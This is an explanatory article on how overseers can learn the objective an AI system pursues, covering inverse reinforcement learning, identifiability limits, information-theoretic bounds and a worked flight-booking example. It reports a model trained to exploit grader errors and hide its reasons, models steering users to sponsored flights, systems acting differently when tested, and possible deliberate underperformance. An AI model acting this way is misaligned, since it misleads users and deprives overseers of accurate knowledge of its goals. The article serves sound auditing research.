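# How quickly human overseers can learn the objective a deployed AI system pursues

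## What does it mean to learn an AI system's objective?

An AI system's objective, also called its reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the system acts to make that score as high as it can. A chess program's objective is short and public: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Developers shape large language models with several kinds of training, but the resulting goals are not written down anywhere in the finished model, as Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Alignment Auditor*. An overseer, meaning the person or team trying to learn what the system is optimising, usually has to infer the objective from the system's actions and answers.

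An AI system's objective explains its behaviour across many cases and extends to cases nobody has tried. Observing good behaviour is not enough to identify it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, taught a model that the automated graders in its training made 52 systematic errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, and it also exploited the other five. A user who finds chocolate in a sushi recipe sees only an odd habit. The five untrained cases justify saying the model has an objective, because the 52 habits have nothing in common except that each earns a high grade.

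### Watching people and watching machines

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the study of such inferences. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who studies how machines can learn human goals, described IRL as the opposite of planning, because it infers a reward function from actions instead of producing actions from a reward function. Economists have long done much the same thing under the name "dynamic discrete choice", and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two traditions together.

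In most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine learns people's objectives by watching what they do. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, which learned from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Far fewer researchers have used IRL to learn a machine's objective, and according to *IR³* (2026), it has seen only limited use for auditing language models after training. An earlier exception in robotics is *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017), which studied how passengers could learn what a self-driving car is optimising.

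The same mathematics applies whether an AI is inferring a human's objective or a human is inferring an AI's, because it needs only an agent that makes choices and an observer who compares those choices with hypotheses about the agent's objective. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats people's everyday guesses about each other's goals as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

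Some of the assumptions are less suited to deployed AI systems. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on imperfect human choosers took the person's behaviour to be fixed over time, whereas developers update deployed systems. Standard IRL also assumes, as Hadfield-Menell noted, that the person does not know the robot is watching. That assumption fails for a strategic system, which takes into account what the overseer learns from its actions.

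### States, actions and noisy choices

A state is the situation the system faces. For an agent that books travel, the state is the customer's request and the flights on sale. An action is something the system can do in that state, such as booking one of the flights. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state, and the reward function scores each action in each state. Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as price, journey time and commission, so learning the objective means learning the weights. Bou and colleagues apply this scheme to language models by treating the prompt as the state and the model's reply as the action.

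Rewards can arrive late, so a system's choices depend on the value of an action: the reward now plus the rewards it can expect afterwards, with later ones counting for less. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest value. Much of the literature assumes a noisily rational agent instead, which chooses better options more often, but not always. The usual formula makes the probability of an action *a* in state *s* proportional to the exponential of its value *Q*:

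P(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/σ)

The sum runs over every available action *b*, and σ sets the amount of noise in the agent's choices. The probability that the agent picks the best action approaches one as σ shrinks towards zero, and all actions become closer to equally likely as σ grows.

Rawat and Rust trace this formula to two different accounts. In the economists' version, the chooser always takes the best option but weighs some things the observer cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. In the machine-learning version, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, and the randomness is real. The difference matters to an overseer because better information about the situation would remove the apparent randomness only in the economists' version.

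Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that the same rule covers many types of feedback, as long as each type can be described as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed those options. A single calculation can therefore use both observed actions and answers to questions.

### Predicting, identifying and verifying

An overseer may want to predict the system's next actions, identify its objective, or verify that the objective is acceptable. These three tasks require quite different amounts of data.

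An overseer can sometimes predict what a system will do without learning its objective. Given enough records of what the system did in each state, the overseer can fit its policy directly, without assuming that the system is rational. This is called imitation learning, and it works as long as new situations resemble old ones. Rawat and Rust illustrate this limit with the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has hardly varied. Past purchases therefore held little direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax, but economists could simulate the answer by first estimating buyers' preferences. An overseer faces the same problem when an airline doubles the commission it pays to a booking agent and no past booking resembles the new situation.

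An observer who knows an AI system's objective may still be unable to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system that chooses treatments. The example assumes that the observer can see the outcome the system maximises and has complete data on ordinary patients. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a new level. Two models of how treatment, blood pressure and disease interact fit all the earlier data but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. The observer cannot tell which model guides the system, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

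Identifying the objective means narrowing the candidates down to the reward function the system is pursuing. This can fail however much data the overseer collects, because different objectives can produce exactly the same behaviour.

Verifying that a system is aligned requires less than learning its objective. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare verification to a driving test, which shows an examiner whether a candidate is fit to drive without a full account of how the candidate thinks about driving. A system meets their criterion if, from every starting state, its policy scores within a small margin of the best achievable result under the human's reward function, so two systems with different objectives can both pass.

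Verifying a system can take far fewer test environments than learning its reward function. Brown and colleagues proved that two test environments are enough to verify a rational system across an infinite family of environments with the same states and the same human reward function. The number needed to determine the reward function itself grows with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. Both results assume the tester can build any environment and read the system's entire policy in it, which nobody can do with a language model. If the tester can only ask for single actions, exact verification is impossible, because a system that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time it is in the same state.

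### Where the evidence comes from

Passive observation is the least intrusive source of evidence, but the overseer takes situations as they come, and many are uninformative. Huang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car on an empty motorway keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit, whatever weight it gives to speed against safety. Merging into an occupied lane is more informative because an aggressive car accelerates and cuts in, while a defensive one brakes and merges behind.

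An overseer using chosen queries sets the situation, for instance by asking the system to choose between two outcomes or by placing it in an environment built for the purpose. Brown and colleagues consider testers who can ask for the reward weights themselves, the rewards of particular states, preferences between two courses of action, or just the next action. Anyone can ask a language model the most direct of these questions in plain English, but the answer is another action by the system and may not reveal its objective. Anthropic had trained its chocolate-loving model never to admit the reasons for its behaviour.

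Access to internals means reading or altering the computations inside the model, and in practice auditors may also get to see training data. Anthropic asked four teams to find out what was wrong with its model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the one without access to the training data. The experiment was small, and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams. Deeper access also does not always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator examine them. Tools that inspect the internals helped with some of the models, but the investigator did best with tools that use only the models' input and output text.

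### A worked example

Suppose a company deploys an agent that books flights. The overseer thinks the agent may favour low price (A), short journeys (B) or commission for the company (C), and has no reason to prefer one guess to another, so each starts with a probability of 1/3. The commission hypothesis is plausible. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that most frontier language models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions contained a soft hint about sponsorship.

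Bayes' rule says how to revise these probabilities after each booking:

P(objective | booking) ∝ P(booking | objective) × P(objective)

The overseer multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of the observed booking if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The first customer has three flights to choose from. One is the cheapest and also pays the highest commission, another is the shortest, and the third is none of these. We assume that the agent is noisily rational and that its favourite flight is worth 1.1σ more than either alternative. The exponential of 1.1 is about 3, so the choice rule gives the favourite a probability of 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 0.6, and each of the others 0.2. The agent books the cheapest flight. That booking had a probability of 0.6 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.6 under C, so A and C now each have a probability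 of 3/7, and B has 1/7.

For the second customer, one flight is the cheapest, another is the shortest, and only the third pays commission. The agent books the third. The likelihoods are now 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and C rises to about 0.69.

| Objective | Start | Likelihood of first booking | After first booking | Likelihood of second booking | After second booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low price | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
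| B: short journeys | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| C: commission | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

The choice of situation matters as much as the number of observations. Ten bookings like the first would nearly eliminate B but leave A and C tied at almost one half each, because A and C predict the same behaviour on that menu. Their KL divergence there (the average evidence one observation gives for the true hypothesis against a rival) is zero. Two bookings like the second would have put C at 0.82.

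The result also depends on how much noise the overseer assumes. If she had assumed that the agent picks its favourite 98% of the time, the same two bookings would have raised the probability of C to 0.99, based on what might have been a single slip. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating how rational the chooser is is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating the noise along with the reward avoids this. Bayes' rule also spreads probability only over the hypotheses on the list, so if the agent really favours one airline that happens to pay commission, the calculation will still give C an increasingly high probability.

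*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) deliberately sets up the informative comparison, though only in simulation. A language model plays a traveller and judges the same travel package twice, once after a sales message from an agent whose instructions include commission and once after a plain factual description. Because the traveller and package stay the same, neither price nor journey time can explain a difference in acceptance rates. For one of the two traveller models, the difference was 7.7 percentage points over 143 pairs, all of them close decisions that a message could change.

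Testing a system in the wrong situation can also hide a tendency. When Maier and colleagues added a request of about thirty tokens asking the assistant for a neutral comparison table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations across ten open-source models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. An overseer who had tested those models only with that request would have largely missed their tendency to make sponsored recommendations.

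## Can behaviour identify an objective at all?

An overseer who knows a system's entire policy, including how often it takes each action in every state, may still be unable to tell what its objective is, because many reward functions lead to exactly that policy. Watching for longer will not help. How far she can narrow down the candidate reward functions depends on how many different environments she sees the system in and on what she assumes about how it turns goals into actions.

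### Why one policy fits many rewards

In 2000 Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions fit the policy of a perfectly rational agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy, so the condition means that the agent could never gain by departing from the policy for a single step. Each possible departure can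 rule out some choices of R, but others always remain.

The all-zero reward function passes this test for every policy, because an agent with nothing to gain can do anything, including what the overseer saw. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves an agent's choices unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

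Potential-based shaping can change a reward function much more. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that assigning any number Φ(s) to each state and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which policies are best. In effect, the agent gains a bonus when it reaches a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

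Other rewards remain consistent with the behaviour only because the environment never requires a trade-off between them. This happened with the booking agent's first customer, for whom the cheapest flight also paid the highest commission.

Amin and Singh use this contrast to divide the problem into two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity covers the all-zero reward and reward functions that produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment with the same states. They proved that two reward functions are equivalent in this sense exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but for rescaled copies this doesn't matter, because the difference never affects behaviour. Experimental ambiguity covers reward functions that fit everything seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. An overseer who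 can place the agent in any environment she likes needs only a small number of environments to eliminate this second kind.

### What a noisy agent gives away

A noisily rational agent reveals more than a perfectly rational one, because the frequencies of its choices show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked whether this extra information is enough to identify the agent's objective. Their noisy agent earns a bonus for varying its behaviour, and their observer has full knowledge of the policy, the environment, the discount factor and the amount of noise λ.

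In a single environment it is not enough. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

then explains the policy perfectly, where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action may lead to. The formula comes from rearranging the choice rule. For this agent, λ log π(a | s) equals the value of the action minus the value of the state, and the value of the action is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The policy determines the first term, and the observer can choose v freely.

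Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values of v. An agent's choice depends on both what it gets now and what it expects later, and its behaviour in one environment does not show how much each contributes.

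### A two-state example

Suppose the booking agent now serves repeat customers. Each customer is either trusting or wary, and the agent books either the cheapest flight or the one with the highest commission. A customer who gets the cheapest flight is trusting next time, and a customer who gets the highest-commission flight is wary. Let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1. The overseer finds that the agent books the cheapest flight 73% of the time with both kinds of customer, so the logarithm of the odds is 1.

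Write g for the immediate advantage of the cheapest flight over the commission flight, and D for the extra value of having a trusting customer. The formula of Cao and colleagues reduces to

log-odds of the cheapest flight = g + γD

so the overseer has one equation, 1 = g + 0.5D, and two unknowns. At least two very different agents fit.

| | Thrifty agent | Commission-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
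| Reward: cheapest flight, trusting customer | 1 | 4 |
| Reward: commission flight, trusting customer | 0 | 5 |
| Reward: cheapest flight, wary customer | 1 | 0 |
| Reward: commission flight, wary customer | 0 | 1 |
| Cheapest flight booked, repeat customers | 73% | 73% |
| Cheapest flight booked, one-off customers | 73% | 27% |

The commission-seeking agent always prefers the commission flight in the moment, but it books cheap flights because trusting customers bring in 4 more per booking, perhaps by buying extras.

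The two agents behave differently in a second environment, where customers never return and each new one is trusting or wary by chance. The choice of flight no longer affects the future, so the log-odds are g. The thrifty agent behaves as before, but the commission-seeking agent books the cheapest flight only 27% of the time. If the overseer sees 27%, she learns that g is −1. She can then use the agent's behaviour with repeat customers to work out that D is 4, which fixes all four rewards up to a constant.

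Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. If an observer sees the same reward function at work in two environments, or under two discount factors, and these are different enough, then she can recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "different enough" into a condition that a computer can check. For each action a, write the row of blocks

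[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the chances of moving between states after that action in the two environments. Stack these rows for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix, meaning the number of independent equations it contains, is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The unknowns are the values of every state in both environments, 2|S| in all, and one must stay free because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The booking example has two states, so it needs a rank of 3, and its matrix has exactly that. When only the discount factor changes, the condition is that the actions differ enough in where they lead.

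Two environments are usually enough in artificial problems. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 sets of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and each had the required rank of 35. Real problems often contain things that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather or the stock market, and then no number of such environments is enough. If an agent likes sunshine but cannot change the weather, that preference never affects its choices. The rank is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of moving between states, so an overseer who estimates those probabilities from data needs a margin of safety.

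The theorem makes two further assumptions that matter for AI systems. The first is that reward depends only on the state and the action. If reward can also depend on the state that follows, changing the environment without changing the discount factor cannot rule out shaping terms. The second is that the objective is the same in both environments. An overseer can easily run the same model in two settings, but a system that acts differently when tested may violate this second assumption.

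### Goals or mistakes?

So far the overseer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, removed that assumption. They describe an agent as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The overseer sees only the resulting policy.

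An agent that always books the flight with the highest commission may want commission and be good at getting it. It may also have no preferences and follow a fixed habit, or it may hate commission and always choose the option it likes least. More generally, for any reward function there is a planner that would produce the observed policy, so without assumptions about the planner, the policy does not constrain the reward. Observing the agent in new environments does not necessarily help, since the same alternative explanations can fit its behaviour in each one.

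The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and argued that this fails too:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can run one on the other and get the policy. A description of the pair is therefore almost a description of the policy, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
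2. The absurd explanations take only a few extra lines of code once the policy is available. "It has no preferences and always does this" needs little more than the policy, and so does "it earns a point for doing whatever it does". They are therefore among the simplest explanations possible.
3. Any explanation has a mirror image, in which the agent has the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it has. This changes two signs and adds almost nothing to the length.
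4. The explanation that people would consider sensible is probably much longer, because it must describe the agent's biases in detail. One example is anchoring, where irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay. An account of a person's biases would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first three steps are proved for programming languages in which the basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture about humans, and it carries over less well to machines. If a system's behaviour comes from a compact goal and a standard search procedure, the true explanation may be about as short as the absurd ones. Preferring the simplest explanation would then produce a tie rather than favour a wrong answer. The mirror-image explanation is a problem in either case.

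### Three replies

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. They must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not get from observation alone. Researchers can build such assumptions into a model of the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several attempts, including work by Evans and colleagues on people who put too much weight on the near future and by Singh and colleagues on attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, and ran into significant practical difficulties. An overseer of a chess program can often read the planner in the source code. Nobody wrote a separate planner for a language model, so its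 overseer has to rely more on assumptions.

Evidence beyond ordinary behaviour can also help. Training data may show what a system was rewarded for, which records of its actions do not. Tests of ability constrain the planner. If a booking agent can reliably pick out the cheapest of fifty fares when asked, it probably isn't booking more expensive ones by mistake. These tests assume that the agent is trying, so checking for deliberate failure would require a different kind of evidence.

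An overseer may not need to separate a system's goal from its planning to predict what it will do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the overseer already knows the whole policy, so it can predict every action whatever the true goal is. Rolland and colleagues proved a related result for noisily rational agents: behaviour in two environments is enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about its reward. They tested this in a grid world of 400 states, where wind beyond the agent's control made the reward impossible to identify. Observing four agents, each under a different wind pattern, was still enough to work out the best policy under a new pattern.

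I find this last reply persuasive only while the planner stays the same.

Suppose two agents have identical records of booking expensive flights, one because it pursues commission and the other because it compares fares badly. If a developer improves both agents' ability to compare fares, the first will get better at finding commission and the second will start booking cheap flights. An overseer who modelled only the agents' old behaviour cannot tell which change to expect.

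### When the assumed planner is wrong

An overseer who makes assumptions about the planner will get some of them wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which of these errors an overseer with unlimited data can make and still infer the right reward.

| What the overseer assumes | What is wrong | What she still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | Anything | Nothing guaranteed |
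| The agent is noisily rational | The amount of noise | The ranking of all policies |
| The agent is noisily rational, with no bonus for variety | The formula for its choices, though the best action is still the most frequent in every state | Which policies are best |
| Any of the above | The discount factor, or the chances of moving between states | Nothing guaranteed |

With unlimited observations, a wrong noise level only rescales the rewards, but with two bookings it determines how much weight a single slip carries. The tolerance for a wrong noise level is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating rationality is particularly harmful.

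The discount factor is a more serious problem, because overseers rarely know it. In the example of the commission-seeking agent with repeat customers, suppose the overseer has somehow learned that D is 4. With the correct γ of 0.5, she calculates that g is 1 − 0.5 × 4, or −1. If she assumes that γ is 0.2, she gets 1 − 0.2 × 4, or +0.2, and concludes that the agent prefers cheap flights. The error in g is D times the error in γ, so even a tiny mistake in γ can reverse her conclusion if the future stakes are large enough.

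Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies the same way, to 1. In any environment where actions make a difference, assuming even a slightly wrong discount factor removes any guarantee that the error is below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same is true of even slightly wrong assumptions about what actions lead to.

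They also found that tiny changes in the observed policy can correspond to huge changes in the reward. For example, an agent that slightly prefers cheap flights and one that slightly prefers commission will both choose almost at random, so they behave almost identically even though their objectives are opposite.

These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. An overseer who can rule out most of them in advance may avoid the problem, as long as she does not rule out the true one. Experimental results are milder. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the agent caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

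### Does the system have an objective at all?

In a single environment, all these methods will always find a reward function that fits the behaviour. The formula of Cao and colleagues produces one for any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, including a policy that chooses actions at random. So a good fit in one environment is no evidence that the system has a goal.

A second environment makes the claim testable, because there may be no reward function that fits both. In the booking example, a single reward function of the kind in the table allows the agent to treat trusting and wary customers differently, but the gap between them in log-odds must be the same for repeat customers as for one-off customers. No such function explains an agent that treats trusting and wary customers alike when they return and favours commission only with wary customers who will never come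 back. The overseer would still have to find out whether the objective changed, her model of the planner was wrong, or there was never a stable objective.

The overseer could still explain the behaviour with a single objective by adding more detail to the state. For instance, a reward function that depends on the wording of the request could account for the drop in sponsored recommendations that Maier and colleagues saw. But with enough such additions, the objective becomes a list of everything the system has done and can no longer be used to predict what it will do in new cases.

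The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sums up the view that having a goal depends partly on who is describing the system. The paper cites earlier work by Orseau and colleagues (2018), who proposed a relative definition of agency in which an observer asks whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. An overseer can apply this by comparing the best objective she can find with a plain list of rules from inputs to outputs, to see which predicts more of the system's behaviour with a shorter description.

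By that standard, Anthropic's chocolate-loving model has an objective, because a list of its trained habits would not have predicted its untrained ones. But Anthropic deliberately trained the model to have that objective, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary training produces one.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives models a goal and measures how far they use their relevant abilities to pursue it, with the aim of separating effort from skill. A model that fails to book the cheapest flight may be unable to compare fares, or it may be able to but not do so, and a simple success rate does not distinguish the two. Earlier work that the paper reviews found that step-by-step reasoning sometimes makes models more goal-directed and sometimes less. A high score means that a model pursues the goal in its instructions, but does not show whether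 it has a goal of its own that stays the same when the instructions change.

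## How much does each answer reveal?

Even when behaviour can identify an objective, an overseer may run out of time before she has seen enough of that behaviour. Information theory sets a minimum number of observations for any method of analysis. This minimum is often surprisingly low, but overseers usually need far more observations because most carry much less information than they could.

### Counting answers

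Suppose the overseer of the booking agent has a list of M possible objectives, exactly one of which is right. She asks yes/no questions, such as whether the agent will book the cheaper of two flights. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n answers, and she can tell all the candidates apart only if each one leads to a different sequence. So 2ⁿ must be at least M, and she needs at least log₂ M answers. With 1,000 candidates she needs at least 10, because nine answers allow only 512 sequences and ten allow 1,024.

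She gets down to ten only if every question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, so that each answer carries about one bit. If only 10% of the candidates predict a yes, the answer carries 0.47 bits on average, because it will usually be no, which rules out just a tenth of the list.

Mistakes make each answer less informative. If the agent acts against its objective a fraction p of the time, an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

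H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

H(p) is the average information needed to tell whether a given answer was a mistake. The overseer receives one bit but doesn't know whether to trust it, so the answer reveals only 1 − H(p) bits.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
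| 45% | 0.007 | about 1,380 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

These figures assume that mistakes are independent. A language model run without randomness gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so asking it a hundred times reveals no more than asking once. The same problem arises if the agent's apparent mistakes come from something the overseer cannot see, such as a seat shortage on one airline, because the agent will repeat its choice for as long as the shortage lasts.

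### Fano's inequality

An overseer may accept some risk of reaching the wrong conclusion. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives the smallest risk she can achieve with a given amount of information:

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

Here I is the number of bits that the observations reveal about the objective, and all M candidate objectives are equally likely at the start. The overseer's probability of error is at least the share of the initial uncertainty that the observations leave unresolved, apart from a one-bit correction.

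Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain the reasoning in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. After the overseer guesses, someone could tell her the truth in two steps. They would first tell her whether her guess was right, which takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, they would then tell her which of the other candidates is correct. These two steps must resolve all the uncertainty that her data left, so if a lot remained, she must have been wrong often.

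Fano's inequality can be loose. With five error-free answers and 1,000 candidates, it gives a lower bound of 40% on the overseer's chance of being wrong. The true figure is about 97%, because five answers sort the candidates into only 32 groups and she has to guess within a group. The inequality is useful because it also covers noisy answers and applies to any method of analysis. For example, if 10% of the answers are wrong and the overseer accepts a 1% risk of error, its exact form implies that she needs at least 19 answers.

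An overseer who needs only a rough answer sometimes needs much less information. If the 1,000 candidates fall into ten equal groups and she would respond in the same way to every objective in a group, she needs only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to identify the group. If half the candidates are acceptable and half are not, finding out whether the system's objective is acceptable takes one bit. In both cases, she needs questions whose answers depend on the objective's group, and these may be hard to find.

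Accepting an incomplete answer can also save very few tests. Scarlett and Cevher illustrate this with group testing, which began in medicine as a way to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples. An overseer could similarly put several suspected triggers for bad behaviour into one prompt. If 3 out of 100 possible triggers are real, there are 161,700 combinations, or 17.3 bits of uncertainty. With 10% of results wrong, she needs at least 33 tests. In large problems of this kind, settling for 90% of the triggers reduces the minimum by only about a tenth. Scarlett and Cevher also show that the minimum stays the same if the tester chooses each test based on earlier results.

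### From a list to a set of weights

Real objectives rarely come from a list of 1,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the candidates form a continuous range. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect behaviour, so the overseer has d − 1 numbers to find. If she wants each to within a fraction ε of its range, she can divide that range into 1/ε slots. This gives (1/ε)^(d−1) combinations, so she needs roughly

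(d − 1) log₂(1/ε) bits

For ten features and an accuracy of 1%, this is about 60 bits. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to continuous ranges like this one, using volumes instead of numbers of candidates.

By this count, learning the weights ten times more accurately takes only 30 more bits, while going from ten features to twenty takes 66 more. If 10% of answers were wrong, the overseer could in principle learn all ten weights to within 1% from about 113 answers. In practice she would need many more, because candidates with nearly equal weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so each observation does little to distinguish them.

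### How fast evidence builds up

The KL divergence measures how well an observation separates two candidates. If the true objective gives each outcome y a probability P(y), and a rival gives it Q(y), the divergence is

D = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

For the booking agent's second customer, each hypothesis was that the agent would book the flight that best fit its objective with probability 0.6, and each of the other two with probability 0.2. Each booking of the commission flight from this menu therefore triples the odds that the agent favours commission rather than low price. A booking of the cheapest flight cuts those odds to a third, and a booking of the shortest leaves them unchanged. If the agent really favours commission, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of 0.6 ln 3 − 0.2 ln 3 per booking, which is about 0.44.

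To bring her risk of error down to δ, the overseer needs odds of about 1/δ to 1. The number of observations is therefore roughly

n ≈ ln(1/δ)/D

For a 1% risk, this gives an average of about 11 bookings if the overseer can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If she has to fix the number in advance, she needs roughly 25 to allow for unlucky runs.

By the formula, cutting the risk of error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of bookings needed. The number rises much more when the objectives are similar. Suppose the agent would choose a certain flight 55% of the time under one hypothesis and 45% under another. Reaching a 1% risk of error then takes about 230 bookings. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it takes about 5,800. Scarlett and Cevher give inequalities showing that D is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in predicted probabilities, unless some outcomes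 are very rare. Learning an objective to accuracy ε therefore tends to take a number of observations proportional to 1/ε², not log(1/ε).

Researchers combine this with Fano's inequality to prove that a learning problem is hard. They look for a set of M candidates far enough apart that confusing them matters, but close enough that no pair has a divergence above some small D. Any method then needs about (ln M)/D observations to tell the candidates apart. Scarlett and Cevher describe choosing this set as something of an art.

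### Learning from comparisons

When developers train AI systems on human preferences, they routinely show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward function to the results. An overseer can swap the roles by giving an AI system pairs of outcomes and fitting a reward function to its choices.

The standard model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. It gives the probability of preferring x to y as

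P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x))/(exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

This is the rule for a noisily rational agent with two options and σ set to 1. Similarly, the difference between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) studied how fast the fitted reward approaches the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and estimated the weights as those that make the recorded choices most likely. With n comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), at least for combinations of features that the data cover, and no method can improve on this rate in general.

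For ten features and an error of 0.01, the rule gives around 100,000 comparisons, ignoring a constant. The earlier count of 113 assumed that the agent makes mistakes 10% of the time on every question, however close the options are. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agent's choice approaches 50/50 as the options approach equal value, and an overseer would need these close comparisons to reduce the error to 0.01.

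Very easy choices are also uninformative. An agent that values one flight 5 units above another will pick it 99.3% of the time, and at 10 units, 99.995% of the time. The overseer would have to watch hundreds of choices to notice the difference. For the same reason, the constant in the bound from Zhu and colleagues grows exponentially with the possible size of the rewards. If the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 5, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee the same accuracy rises almost 900-fold. This is a worst case, and typical data may require far fewer comparisons.

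### What the comparisons leave out

The √(d/n) rule applies only to combinations of features that vary in the data. Suppose an overseer gives the booking agent many pairs of flights, and in every pair one flight is a unit cheaper and pays a unit more in commission. If the agent picks that flight 88% of the time, its weights on low price and commission add up to 2 under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Weight on low price | Weight on commission | Cheap flight with high commission | Cheap flight with low commission |
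|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

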